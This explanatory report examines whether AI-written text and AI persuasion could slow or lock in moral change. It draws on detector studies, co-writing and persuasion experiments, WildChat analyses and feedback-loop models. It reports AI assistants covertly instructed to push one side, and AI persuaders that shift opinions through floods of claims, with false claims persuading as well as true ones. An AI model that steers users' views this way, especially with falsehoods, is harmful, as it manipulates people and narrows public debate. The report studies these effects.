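### What do models do to the mix of views?

The quarter in the example is an invented number. To find the real one, researchers would have to compare how often a view appears in a model's training text with how often it appears in the model's own writing, and repeat this over several generations of models. Most research on model collapse has instead measured the quality and variety of the text.

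*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) comes closer, because it tests whether repeated training on synthetic biographies strengthens social biases, such as links between a person's demographic group and their profession. To separate the effect of synthetic text from the effect of more training, the researchers also trained a model repeatedly on only the original biographies. They describe the effect of synthetic data as bias amplification. A link between women and nursing is not a moral opinion, but a model could pass on a moral assumption in much the same way, through the roles it gives different people.

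Dolezal and colleagues compared web pages that a detector had classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted with other web pages. The AI pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than the other pages were. In months with more AI text, the sampled pages as a whole were also more alike. The researchers found no significant sign that AI text had made pages less accurate or more uniform in style, although most of the American adults they surveyed believed it had.

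They suggest that the range of acceptable opinion online may be narrowing. Their measure can't establish that, because it compares the overall meaning of pages without recording the opinions expressed. People may also use AI mostly for repetitive kinds of pages, such as descriptions of roofing businesses, which resemble each other whoever writes them.

AI pages were also more positive, with an average sentiment score of 0.70 against 0.34 for other pages. If AI wrote a quarter of a corpus, the average would rise to 0.43. This could affect moral views, because people who want a practice to end usually begin by complaining about it. A corpus with proportionally less complaint would give a new model fewer examples of how people object to things, even if no AI page discussed moral questions.

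The number of different models that write the AI text also matters. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites 2025 research in which relying on a few synthetic sources instead of many made the resulting model more fragile. Dolezal and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether the damage occurs only when a model learns from its own family's output or also when many different models contribute. Competing models' errors could partly cancel if they understate different views, but not if they all understate the same ones.

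### Can developers filter AI text out?

A developer could remove most AI pages in English by running Open Pangram on every page and dropping those it flags. If AI wrote a quarter of the pages in a corpus, a filter with a catch rate of 72.5% and a false alarm rate of 4.5% would cut the AI fraction to about 9%, and the view on pets would settle at 1.87% instead of 1.6%. Real results would probably be worse, because the analysis by Visokay and colleagues suggests that the detector catches a smaller share of AI text on recent English web pages than in tests. It also caught only 36% of the non-English test texts.

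Filtering also removes human writing, and more of some kinds than others. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 28.5% of the bilingual pages from before 2022. Of 1,000 bilingual pages from August 2026, about 200 would contain AI text, and the filter would remove roughly 145 of those along with about 225 human pages. Visokay and colleagues think a site's template often triggers the detector, and a page can count as bilingual merely because its menu is in another language, so the false alarms may not be due to how bilingual people write. Among English-only pages, the false alarm rate was 7.9% on the most central sites and under 3% on the least central, so the filter would discard the largest share of human writing on the most central sites, which have the least AI text.

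Such errors can matter more than the AI text. Suppose the filter wrongly removed a quarter of the human passages that argue against owning pets, perhaps because many of their authors write bilingual pages. The view would then settle at about 1.5%, lower than with no filter. In this example, the view ends up less common with the filter than without it once the filter wrongly removes more than about 18% of the human passages that express it.

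Better detectors would avoid much of this. The commercial detector that Visokay and colleagues used as a check wrongly flagged two of 20,100 human pages and, judging by the test results, caught about 87% of AI texts in one English collection. The main obstacle is cost, which He and Govindan estimate would be over 300 times as high as for the free detector they used. A cheaper precaution is to remove a page only if two different detectors flag it. Open Pangram and a second free detector, Binoculars, both flagged only about 0.3% of the English pages from before 2022. But in the latest crawls, Binoculars flagged only 8–13% of the pages that Open Pangram did, so this rule would leave most of the suspected AI text in place.

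Judging whole sites also reduces mistakes. He and Govindan's method wrongly labelled only about 0.12% of human sites as mostly AI-written. One of those sites hosted the Bible, which the detector scored as highly predictable, probably because it appears so often in models' training data. A developer who filtered this way could lose a text that has shaped moral views for centuries. Their free detector also failed to recognise text from the newest models, whose output will dominate the next corpus.

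It is also unclear how a developer should treat text that people and models wrote together. In one test, Open Pangram flagged 94% of essays and scientific texts that people had written with a model's help. Someone who drafts an argument about assisted dying and asks a model to improve the grammar has still expressed their own view, but a page filter would often delete the text. He and Govindan's method, however, misclassified at most three of 328 sites whose human text a model had only polished. Dolezal and colleagues point out that AI can help non-native speakers and people with limited literacy take part in public discussion. Removing all AI-assisted text would make their views rarer in the corpus.

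### Records of where text came from

Developers could identify AI-written text from records of its origin instead of guessing from the text itself. A model could, for example, leave a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, in everything it writes. Dolezal and colleagues consider watermarks too easy to get around. They favour cryptographic records showing that a person produced the text, similar to the C2PA standard, which attaches a signed history to a file.

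Such records would help most with future writing, because nearly all existing human text lacks them. A developer would have to either discard most of the web or accept uncertified pages, which would let AI text back in. People who hold unpopular moral views may also prefer to write anonymously. And a signature can show that a person wrote the words, but not whether they took the opinion from a model.

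Without records of authorship, age is the most reliable sign that a person wrote a text. Almost all text from before 2022 was written by people, so a developer could avoid nearly all AI text by training on nothing newer. But the model would know none of the moral arguments people have made since. Weighting the corpus towards universities and governments has a milder version of the same problem, because a new moral view may spread for years among people who write elsewhere before an institution adopts it.

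## Do AI models change the opinions that people later write down?

Removing every AI-written page from a training corpus would not remove AI's influence on what people write. In the earlier example, 2% of passages about pets argue against owning them. If conversations with models led a fifth of the people who write such passages to stop writing them, the view's share of human writing would fall to 1.6%. That is the same share as when AI wrote a quarter of the corpus and nobody's opinion changed.

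Whether this matters in practice depends on how far models move people's opinions, how long the effect lasts and whether models push most people the same way. Experiments have measured the size of the immediate effect fairly well, but there is much less evidence on the other two.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Some of them got suggestions that favored the view that social media is good for society, and the rest got suggestions that favored the opposite view. Another 500 people then judged which side the sentences in the replies took.

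Participants who wrote alone were slightly critical of social media, with 38% of their sentences arguing that it is bad and 28% that it is good. Those with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for the assistant's side. On a scale from −1 (every sentence critical) to 1 (every sentence favourable), people writing alone averaged about −0.1. The favourable assistant raised the average by about 0.29, making it mildly favourable.

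Little of this effect came from copying. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant. Some accepted suggestions so they could finish quickly, and people who spent less than 160 seconds on the task were influenced more. But those who took four to six minutes still moved clearly towards the assistant's side.

The participants' opinions also shifted, though less than their writing did. In a survey after the task, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said social media was good for society, against 35% of those who wrote alone. The assistants shifted opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, compared with about 0.5 for the posts. A model trained on the posts would therefore learn a larger change of opinion than the participants experienced.

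The experiment probably overstates how much an ordinary assistant changes people's opinions. GPT-3 tended to follow the writer's own opinion, so the researchers repeatedly inserted hidden instructions to keep it arguing for one side. Even so, when the assistant contradicted participants' views, only 30% of them thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

Social media is a fairly mild topic, but a later experiment included clearly moral ones. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, tested 2,582 people and again found that their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. The issues included the death penalty and voting by people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which covered the version published in March 2026. Digital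 Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the change. The suggestions also had more effect than giving people finished arguments to read. The researchers think this is because people were writing the biased views themselves, which can change a person's attitude.

Particle's *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that opinions shifted by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, but this is a news aggregator's summary and needs checking against the paper. Both sets of experiments measured attitudes straight after the writing task. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), the team was still investigating at the time how long the effect lasts.

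### Conversations meant to persuade

People also discuss their opinions with models directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

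| Persuader | Rise in agreement over the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13.9 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote almost 300 words per reply and made about 37 factual claims in a typical conversation, while even the coached debaters made about five. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which were false.

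These results show what models can do when a researcher instructs them to persuade. An assistant helping someone plan a holiday has no such instruction, and one that answers a moral question neutrally may not change the user's opinion at all. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which ordinary conversations with chatbots changed people's political views, so everyday use probably has some effect.

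### How much of the effect lasts?

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again, and 2,782 from the policy experiments answered, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (uncertainty range 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

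The remaining effect of 1.9 points is small, but people's views usually change slowly. If answers on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of about 30, which is a guess, the effect is about 0.06 standard deviations. Lersch found that adults' views typically move about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. The change that remains after one conversation might therefore be nearly as large as a decade of ordinary change, although the margin of error is wide and it could be much smaller.

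The effects of repeated conversations may not add up. Suppose someone has a similar conversation about the same issue every ten months, and about a seventh of the total shift survives each time. The lasting part would level off at just over 2 points. If the 1.9 points left ten months after each conversation were permanent, five conversations would add almost 10. The researchers followed up only once, so they can't tell which case is closer to the truth. For the same reason, Kiley and Vaisey needed three interviews to separate lasting changes of mind from temporary ones.

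Even a lasting effect on individuals does not automatically change a population's average, because models may argue for different sides with different people. A rough estimate of the change is:

```
lasting shift in average opinion =
  share of people who discuss the issue with a model
  × lasting effect on each of them
  × (share of arguments for one side − share for the other)

= 0.30 × 1.9 × (0.70 − 0.30)
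= about 0.2 points on the 100-point scale
```

These shares are invented. In the experiment, every persuader argued for the assigned position, so the last factor was 1. In ordinary use, that factor depends mainly on whether the popular models lean the same way by default. The estimate also leaves out people who repeat what a model told them, which could increase the effect, and opposing campaigners, who could reduce it.

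Models could influence a corpus more than they influence the population, because a comment can outlast the change of opinion behind it. Someone who discusses assisted dying with a model may post a comment about it the same evening, while most of the effect on their opinion remains. Ten months later their opinion has largely returned to where it was, but the comment is still online, and the next crawl may collect it as a person's considered view for later models to learn from.

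### Do written views become more alike?

Models could also make opinions more uniform, which researchers call homogenisation. This can happen even if the average barely moves, for example if a model draws people on both sides towards a cautious middle position. Persuasion in one direction can have a similar effect, because people who already agree have less room to move. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of participants who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. If most people heard the same side from the same model, they would disagree much less, at least for a while.

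Much of the evidence on homogenisation concerns wording. Jakesch and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who wrote with suggestions produced shorter, more predictable text with more standard phrases. Two people can use the same phrases to argue opposite sides, so this does not show that the writers' opinions converged. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on search tools powered by language models as evidence that opinions become less varied.

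*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an experiment in which people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. People changed their answer about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed, compared with 0.3% when it agreed. Working with the biased AI also made people's own judgements more biased. Judging faces is far simpler than judging whether a practice is wrong, and people probably hold moral views more firmly. But if thousands of people adjust their answers to match one system, their mistakes become more alike.

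Qiu and colleagues point out that models that adapt to each user replace one shared echo chamber with a small one for each person. Differences between people would survive, although each person might hear fewer objections to their own views.

### Evidence from 837,989 conversations

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of narrowing in real use, in a large version of WildChat. It contains 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models, held through a third-party website over about a year. The paper also models the feedback loop mathematically and simulates it with AI agents, but these conversations are its only new evidence about real people.

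The researchers had a language model list the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "spirituality". They arranged the 5.4 million resulting concepts in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch, and had another model pick out the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. To measure how varied the concepts in people's messages were, they took random pairs and found the smallest branch containing both:

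```
diversity =
  1 − log(average of (concepts in whole tree ÷ concepts in shared branch))
      ÷ log(concepts in whole tree)
```

If the tree held a million concepts and every pair shared a branch of a thousand, the diversity would be 0.5. It would be 1 if the pairs had nothing in common and 0 if people mentioned only one concept.

Qiu and colleagues expected diversity to fall over time. The diversity of value-laden concepts did fall over the year among people using GPT-4, but it rose among those using GPT-3.5. The researchers suggest that rises may reflect people discovering more uses for the models.

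They also expected diversity to start falling faster whenever the website switched to a new version of a model. To test this, they fitted one curve to the period before each switch and another to the period after, and checked whether the trend changed direction abruptly at that date. Other influences usually change gradually, so an abrupt change points to the switch as the cause. The trend in the diversity of value-laden concepts turned downward at all three switches they could test, which were to the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo and the June 2023 and January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

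These results depend partly on the measure of diversity. The researchers tried six combinations of measure and data, and the drop in diversity after the switch to the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo was statistically significant in only two. In one of the other four, diversity seemed to rise. The evidence for the other two switches was stronger.

A new version might also attract different users, which could change the mix of concepts without changing anybody's interests. To check this, Qiu and colleagues followed individual heavy users (181 to 272 people, depending on the measure). Diversity was lower after version updates on all six measures, but the difference was significant on only two (p = 0.030 and 0.035), and not on their main measure (p = 0.07). Neither of the two results would be significant after the usual correction for six comparisons, which lowers the threshold from 0.05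 to about 0.008. That correction is too strict here because the measures overlap, but the evidence is still weak.

Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they do not know why the drops happened. Something else could have changed at about the same time, such as the news or the tasks people used the site for.

### Had the new versions learned from newer text?

A loop through public text could explain the drops only if the new versions were trained on more recent text than the ones they replaced. Published training cutoffs rule this out for two of the three switches. The dates below come from Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service models*. OpenAI's *Models*, a page from February 2024, gives the same dates for the versions it lists.

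| New version | Cutoff of the version it replaced | Its own cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | September 2021 | September 2021 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | September 2021 | September 2021 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | April 2023 | December 2023 |

Both versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo were pretrained on text from no later than September 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the drops after those switches were not caused by models relearning opinions that ChatGPT's users had published.

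The new version of GPT-4 Turbo had a training cutoff eight months later, but eight more months of text would normally change a corpus's average content only slightly. For feedback through training data to cause an abrupt change, ChatGPT's users would also have had to narrow their interests, publish text reflecting this, and have that text influence a model strongly enough to narrow users' interests again, all by early 2024. That is possible but seems unlikely.

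New human opinions could also have entered through post-training, which the cutoffs do not cover. Qiu and colleagues count this as part of the loop. OpenAI may have used recent conversations or ratings to tune any of the three versions, but it has published little about this. The improvements it lists are technical. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo could call functions in other software, the January 2024 version followed requested formats more accurately, and the new GPT-4 Turbo was less likely to leave tasks unfinished. Any of these improvements might have changed what people asked for. For example, if more people used the models for routine, structured tasks, their messages could have become less varied without any change in their values.

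OpenAI probably did not train the new versions on WildChat's own conversations either. The website used OpenAI's programming interface, and OpenAI says that it has not trained on data sent that way since March 2023 unless the customer agrees. Qiu and colleagues reply that this makes no difference if WildChat's users resemble OpenAI's users in general. This is reasonable because the policy does not cover ChatGPT itself, but it is hard to check whether people who use a free mirror site are typical.

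At most, the WildChat results suggest that new versions changed what people talked about. A feedback loop also requires that the new versions had learned this from people, which the results do not show.

### Does variety of topics measure moral opinion?

The concepts in the analysis are mostly topics. Someone who asks why abortion is wrong and someone who asks why it is a right would probably both add "abortion" to the list. A hundred people who discussed only abortion would score very low even if they were evenly split on it. A hundred people who discussed a hundred different moral issues could score close to 1 even if they accepted the model's view on every one. A drop in the score is therefore weak evidence about whether people's moral opinions became more alike.

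The list can also contain ideas the user never mentioned, because the language model that compiles it adds related concepts. In the paper's example, a person asks whether any government has studied "reality shifting", the belief that people can move their awareness to other realities. The model adds "conspiracy theory" and "spirituality" to that person's concepts. Some of the measured variety may therefore reflect the model's associations rather than the user's thinking.

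Messages to a chatbot also differ from what people publish. A student who asks for help with an essay on religion may have no opinion about religion, and the message will not usually appear on the public web. To learn whether models narrow moral opinion, researchers would have to record which side people take on the same issue before and after an update. Bhatia and colleagues classified models' answers this way, and a similar method could work for people's messages.

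### Could models speed up moral change?

The same experiments also support a more hopeful possibility. Instead of drawing people back to older views, models could introduce them to arguments they would not otherwise meet. Someone who has never known a vegetarian could ask a model for the case against eating meat and get a detailed answer. New arguments may have helped change Americans' minds about same-sex relationships, and a model can at least supply arguments.

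Models might also correct false beliefs that support a moral view, such as a mistaken idea about what a minority group believes or does. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which conversations with AI persuaded people to reject conspiracy theories, and other research in which AI persuaded people to adopt them. They also found that false claims persuade about as well as true ones, which suggests that the benefit depends on the model's accuracy. Some of the models they tested were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

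Some evidence suggests that models can change moral behaviour as well as stated opinions. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, while those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate and found no detectable effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

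Cheap persuasion could still help new moral causes in particular. Established groups can already pay for advertising and canvassers, while a small charity or a few activists could use a model to hold conversations they don't have the staff for. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility but warn that the best-funded groups may benefit more.

The direction of any change also depends on what models say when they aren't told to argue for anything. Most of the models that Daryani and colleagues tested predicted stronger self-expression values in countries than surveys found. If models' own answers lean the same way, everyday use might move people towards those values faster than they would have moved otherwise. But the test measured the models' predictions about other people, so this is only a guess. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*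 describes a similar hope, that consistently objective advice from AI could reduce discrimination, but predicts that some biased systems will remain in use.

Developers can also decide which positions their models will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues think this could give AI companies considerable power over public debate even if everyone has access to the same models. A campaign for an unpopular cause might use a model to argue its case cheaply and well, but only while the company that developed the model allowed it.

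## When would the feedback loop freeze values, and when would it only slow change?

Measurements of AI text, inherited stances and persuasion each cover one part of the feedback loop. They do not show whether the loop would stop moral change or only slow it, because that depends on how the parts combine over many generations of AI models. Researchers can work this out with mathematical models, but the answers depend on assumptions about people and AI that may be wrong.

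### A simple model of the loop

The model below is only an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. Let h be the percentage of people who support some practice and m the percentage of an AI model's answers that support it. Without AI, support would rise by g points between one AI model and the next. People also move a fraction b of the way towards the AI model's position. Each new AI model mixes current human opinion with its predecessor's position, which has weight a:

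```
next h = h + g − b × (h − m)
next m = (1 − a) × h + a × m
```

The weight a covers everything a new version takes from the old one, including AI-written pages, example answers and ratings.

Suppose people and the AI model both start at 30% support, with g at 2 points, b at 0.1 and a at 0.25. After one generation people are at 32%, but the new AI model is still at 30%, because it learned from opinion before the rise. In the next generation the AI model draws people back by a tenth of the gap, or 0.2 points, so they reach 33.8% while the AI model reaches 31.5%. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows how the gap between them develops:

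```
next gap = g + (a − b) × gap
```

The gap settles where this equation returns the same number. Putting that gap back into the first equation gives the speed at which opinion then changes:

```
long-run gap   = g ÷ (1 − a + b)

long-run speed = g − b × gap
               = g × (1 − a) ÷ (1 − a + b)
```

With g at 2 and b at 0.1, the results are:

| Weight of the old AI model (a) | Points of change per generation | Points by which the AI model trails people | Generations for a 40-point change |
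|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 1.82 | 22 |
| 0.25 | 1.76 | 2.35 | 23 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 18.2 | 220 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | never |

Without AI, a 40-point change would take 20 generations. With AI, it takes slightly longer even when a is 0, because the AI model always learns from the previous generation's opinions. The loop slows change by about 12% when a is 0.25 and by half when a is 0.9. These percentages do not depend on g, so the loop slows fast and slow moral changes by the same proportion.

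Change runs at half speed when b equals 1 − a, meaning that the AI model influences people as strongly as people influence the next AI model. Heavy inheritance between versions therefore slows change little if AI models barely influence people. In persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, one conversation still had an effect of about 1.9 points after ten months. If participants started about 50 points from the position the AI argued for, that is about 4% of the gap. If 30% of people had one such conversation per generation, b would be about 0.01, and with a at 0.9 change would still run at 1.8 points per generation. Daily use might move people further, so b could be much larger, but no experiment has measured it over years.

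Releasing versions more often helps only if it brings more human opinion into the AI models. Suppose a developer releases two versions a year instead of one, which halves g and b for each version. If a stays at 0.9, change speeds up from 1 point a year to 1.33. But if each version also takes in half as much human opinion, so that a rises to 0.95, the speed stays at 1 point a year.

### What would bring change to a stop?

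In this model, change stops completely only if a is 1 or g falls to zero. If a is 1, each new version repeats the old one's position exactly. People settle 20 points ahead of it, where the pull back (a tenth of 20) cancels the 2 points they would otherwise gain.

AI text on the web is unlikely to raise a to nearly 1 by itself while people write most pages. A developer who keeps all its old text could get closer. Suppose it adds the same amount of new human text each generation and the AI model's position is the average of its corpus. In the tenth generation the new text is a tenth of the corpus, so a is 0.9, and in the thirtieth a is about 0.97. The speed of change would fall from 1 point per generation to about 0.5 and keep falling towards zero. If the amount of text grew by 20% each generation instead, new text would stay at about 17% of the corpus and change would continue at 1.25 points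 per generation.

Post-training could stop change more easily. A developer might keep the same written principles or the same old ratings for every version. The second equation then has to mix human opinion with a fixed position p, because the old AI model's position at least moves a little each time and the principles do not:

```
next m = (1 − a) × h + a × p

people stop at: p + g ÷ (a × b)
```

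If a new version gives 90% weight to its predecessor, change continues at half speed for as long as people keep pushing. If it gives that weight to unchanging principles instead (a at 0.9, with b at 0.1), change stops once people are about 22 points ahead of the fixed position. A smaller weight on those principles may never stop change. With a at 0.25, the stopping point would be 80 points ahead, so a society that started at 30% support would reach full support first.

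Change could also stop if g falls. The model treats g as constant, but people produce it by arguing, living openly in ways others disapprove of, and raising children with different views. If AI models persuade some dissenters and other dissenters stop writing, fewer people encounter the new view and g may shrink.

Suppose g starts at 2 points and falls by a tenth with each generation. The pushes of 2, 1.8, 1.62 and so on add up to 20 points. The loop reduces that total by its usual proportion, so with a at 0.25, support rises by 17.6 points and then stops. A society that began at 30% would stay just short of a majority, even though three quarters of each new AI model's position came from people. The gap would also close, so the AI model would match public opinion perfectly.

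Cohort replacement is probably the part of g most exposed to this. In the earlier example, it added 4 points in a decade because newcomers were 40 points more supportive than the people who died. If young people formed their views with the same few AI models their parents used, that difference might shrink to 10 points, and replacement would add only 1 point.

There is no direct evidence that g has fallen. A standstill can also end, as it did when American acceptance of same-sex relationships rose rapidly after 1991. It becomes a freeze only if too few people still hold the new view to restart the change. Some of what produces g, such as learning that a friend is gay, also does not depend on text.

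### Counting the same evidence twice

Qiu and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion with a different model. In it, the loop can freeze beliefs even while everyone keeps receiving new evidence. They use "lock-in" to mean that a whole population confidently holds false beliefs, which is narrower than value lock-in.

In their model, a group of people and one AI model all try to estimate the same true number. Each of them makes a new, imprecise observation in every round. Everyone has a private estimate, which is the average of their own observations, and a combined estimate, which also draws on what others believe. People learn about one another only through the AI model. Each side treats the other's combined estimate as additional evidence and discounts it by a trust factor between them:

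```
confidence in combined estimate =
  number of own observations
  + sum of (trust × the other side's previous confidence)
```

This would be the right way to combine independent evidence, since a hundred people who have each looked at something separately know more than one person. But the AI model's estimate already includes what each person told it, so part of what they hear back is their own earlier observation. They count it as new, become more confident, and pass the extra confidence on to the AI model, which counts it again.

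Whether the double counting gets out of hand depends on how much confidence returns after one trip from people to the AI model and back. With N agents in total, of which N − 1 are people, lock-in follows if:

```
(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 > 1

λ1 = the AI model's trust in each person
λ2 = each person's trust in the AI model
```

With 101 agents (100 people and the AI model), trust above 0.1 in both directions is enough. Suppose both trust factors are 0.2, so the left side is 4. Each person starts with one observation, and the AI model counts a fifth of each, for a total of 20 observations. Each person then counts a fifth of the AI model's 20, which is 4. The next trip turns the 4 into 16, and after ten trips the original observation counts for about a million. People make only one real observation per round, which is too little to offset that growth. If both trust factors are 0.05, only a quarter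 of the confidence comes back on each trip. The repeated confidence then shrinks, and new observations bring everyone to the right answer.

The appendix writes some versions of the theorem with the symbol for private estimates, but the proof uses combined estimates. The theorem can only hold for combined estimates, because a private estimate is the average of a person's own observations and gets closer to the truth as those observations accumulate. A person in this model could therefore escape the feedback loop by relying only on their own experience.

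Qiu and colleagues prove that the combined estimates never settle exactly on the truth, but they can still end up close to it. If a single observation is typically wrong by 10 points and people's errors are independent, the average of a hundred first observations is wrong by about 1 point, and the group would lock in an estimate roughly that accurate. The error is large only if people start with the same mistake. That could easily happen with a moral question, since most people in a society may share a prejudice.

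The condition also becomes easier to meet as the AI model gains users. With a million users, trust of just over 0.001 in each direction would be enough, so almost any popular chatbot would cause lock-in. That result depends on the assumption that the AI model adds up its users' confidence without limit. A language model learns to predict the mix of views in its training text, which is closer to averaging. If the AI model's trust in all its users added up to 1, lock-in would require people's trust in the AI model to exceed 1. People would generally have to give the AI model's evidence more weight than the AI model itself did, which seems unlikely. The averaging version resembles the simple loop model, where the AI model's influence may be large or small but doesn't grow by itself.

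Qiu and colleagues' analysis of WildChat did not estimate anyone's trust, so it can't show whether real use meets the condition.

### Simulations in which everyone came to agree

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 language-model agents on four topics. The starting opinions came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In each round, every agent consulted an "authority", also a language model, which could see the group's opinions, and then updated its own opinion. Each opinion received a score between 0 and 1 according to which side it favoured.

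On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one extreme, around 0.9 or 0.1. On the legacy of Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the American Supreme Court justice who did not retire after a second cancer diagnosis, the average opinion rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9. The pattern was the same across eight runs and with different starting opinions.

The published transcripts show how quickly individual agents changed. One agent began with the opinion that Ginsburg had lost her legacy because of her pride. The authority saw this opinion along with five from the group, at least two of them critical, and replied that her decision to stay reflected resilience and dedication. The agent, which had been told to treat the authority as an expert and to have slightly elevated trust in it, then concluded that her resilience justified staying.

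Much of the result seems to come from instructing agents to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex, which would push opinions towards the extremes whatever the authority said. The authority had to choose one of the existing opinions, and agents received no new evidence between rounds. This corresponds to g being zero in the simple model, so nothing could renew disagreement once it had disappeared. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations are simplified and hope to study agents that receive new evidence as well as the authority's view.

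Language models are also poor stand-ins for people in this kind of experiment. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) cites DEBATE, a benchmark based on human discussions of more than a hundred topics, in which groups of role-playing models converged much more than human groups did. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) likewise describes the convergence of language models as unnaturally strong. A group of models can also move towards one side because the underlying model already favours it, whatever the agents argue. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) found that connected agents usually reached consensus, and that their final position seemed to depend on the topic and the model's biases.

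The simulations therefore show that beliefs can converge when nearly all conditions favour it, but they do not help much in estimating how strongly real people would converge.

### What does retraining settle on?

Performative prediction is the theory of predictions that change what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower a high interest rate because it expects a default, which makes default more likely. The bank then retrains its model on the results, and the new model changes the results again. An AI model that learns from people it has influenced is in a similar position.

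Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining on the data it has helped to produce returns the same model. They illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same mathematics works for opinion. Suppose 70% of a group would support some practice if there were no AI, and that support shifts by a fifth of the distance between the forecast and 50%:

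```
support = 70 + 0.2 × (forecast − 50)
```

A model that forecasts 70% raises support to 74%. After retraining it forecasts 74%, support becomes 74.8%, and both soon settle at 75%. The forecast now matches support exactly, but five points of that support exist because of the model. In a second group, where 30% would support the practice without AI, the same process settles at 25%. Retraining has widened the difference between the groups from 40 points to 50, so a stable point can exaggerate people's views as well as hold them back.

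Stability therefore means only that the model and the people it influences have stopped changing each other. It does not imply that their shared view is good or that people would have reached it without the model.

A stable model also need not be the most accurate one. In the example, a forecast of about 83% would have a lower average squared error than the stable forecast of 75%, even though support would reach only about 77%. This is because opinion is easier to predict in a more uniform group, and the reduced uncertainty outweighs the error in the forecast. Ordinary retraining does not optimize for this, because it fits each model to data that already exists. But a developer who tuned a model for accuracy while accounting for its influence would have a reason to make people more alike.

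Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if a small change in the model causes only a limited change in the data and the measure of error has a suitable shape. Otherwise, retraining can fail to converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when models strongly influence people, a single stable model may not exist or may be extremely hard to compute.

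Their framework also assumes that the same model causes the same reaction whenever a developer releases it, which rules out moral change from other causes. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, drops that assumption and lets human responses drift over time. As long as the model's influence stays below a limit, two developers who start from different models and retrain on the same changing population end up with the same model, even if the population never settles. In that case, the model keeps changing with the population.

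### Does the old influence fade?

Hardt's main result is more optimistic than the earlier theory. He assumes that part of what people do does not depend on the model, and calls this part the stable signal. If 90% of clicks on a platform come from how prominently it displays an item and 10% from the item's quality, repeated retraining will still eventually rank items by quality, as long as the developer limits the size of the model's predictions, either with a penalty or by rescaling them after each round. With rescaling, a measure of the distance from the correct ranking shrinks by at least a tenth per round in this example, so it falls by 90% within 22 rounds.

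As Hardt puts it, retraining recovers the direction of the signal but not its size. A model might learn which of two practices people independently consider worse but misjudge how much worse.

Hardt applies the same idea to language models that learn from a mixture of human text and the previous model's output:

```
distance from human text after retraining =
  AI share × distance before retraining
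```

If AI text makes up a quarter of each training set, an old model's peculiarities shrink to under 2% of their original size in three rounds. With 90% AI text, they take between six and seven rounds to halve. The old influence still disappears eventually if the human share shrinks slowly, from a half to a third, a quarter and so on. But if the share shrinks faster, from a quarter to a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, half of the old influence remains for ever, even though every training set contains some new human text.

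Old influence fades more slowly when developers keep all their earlier data. If each round adds equal amounts of human and AI text, the remaining influence halves only when the number of rounds has quadrupled. Influence that has halved by round 10 would halve again at about round 40.

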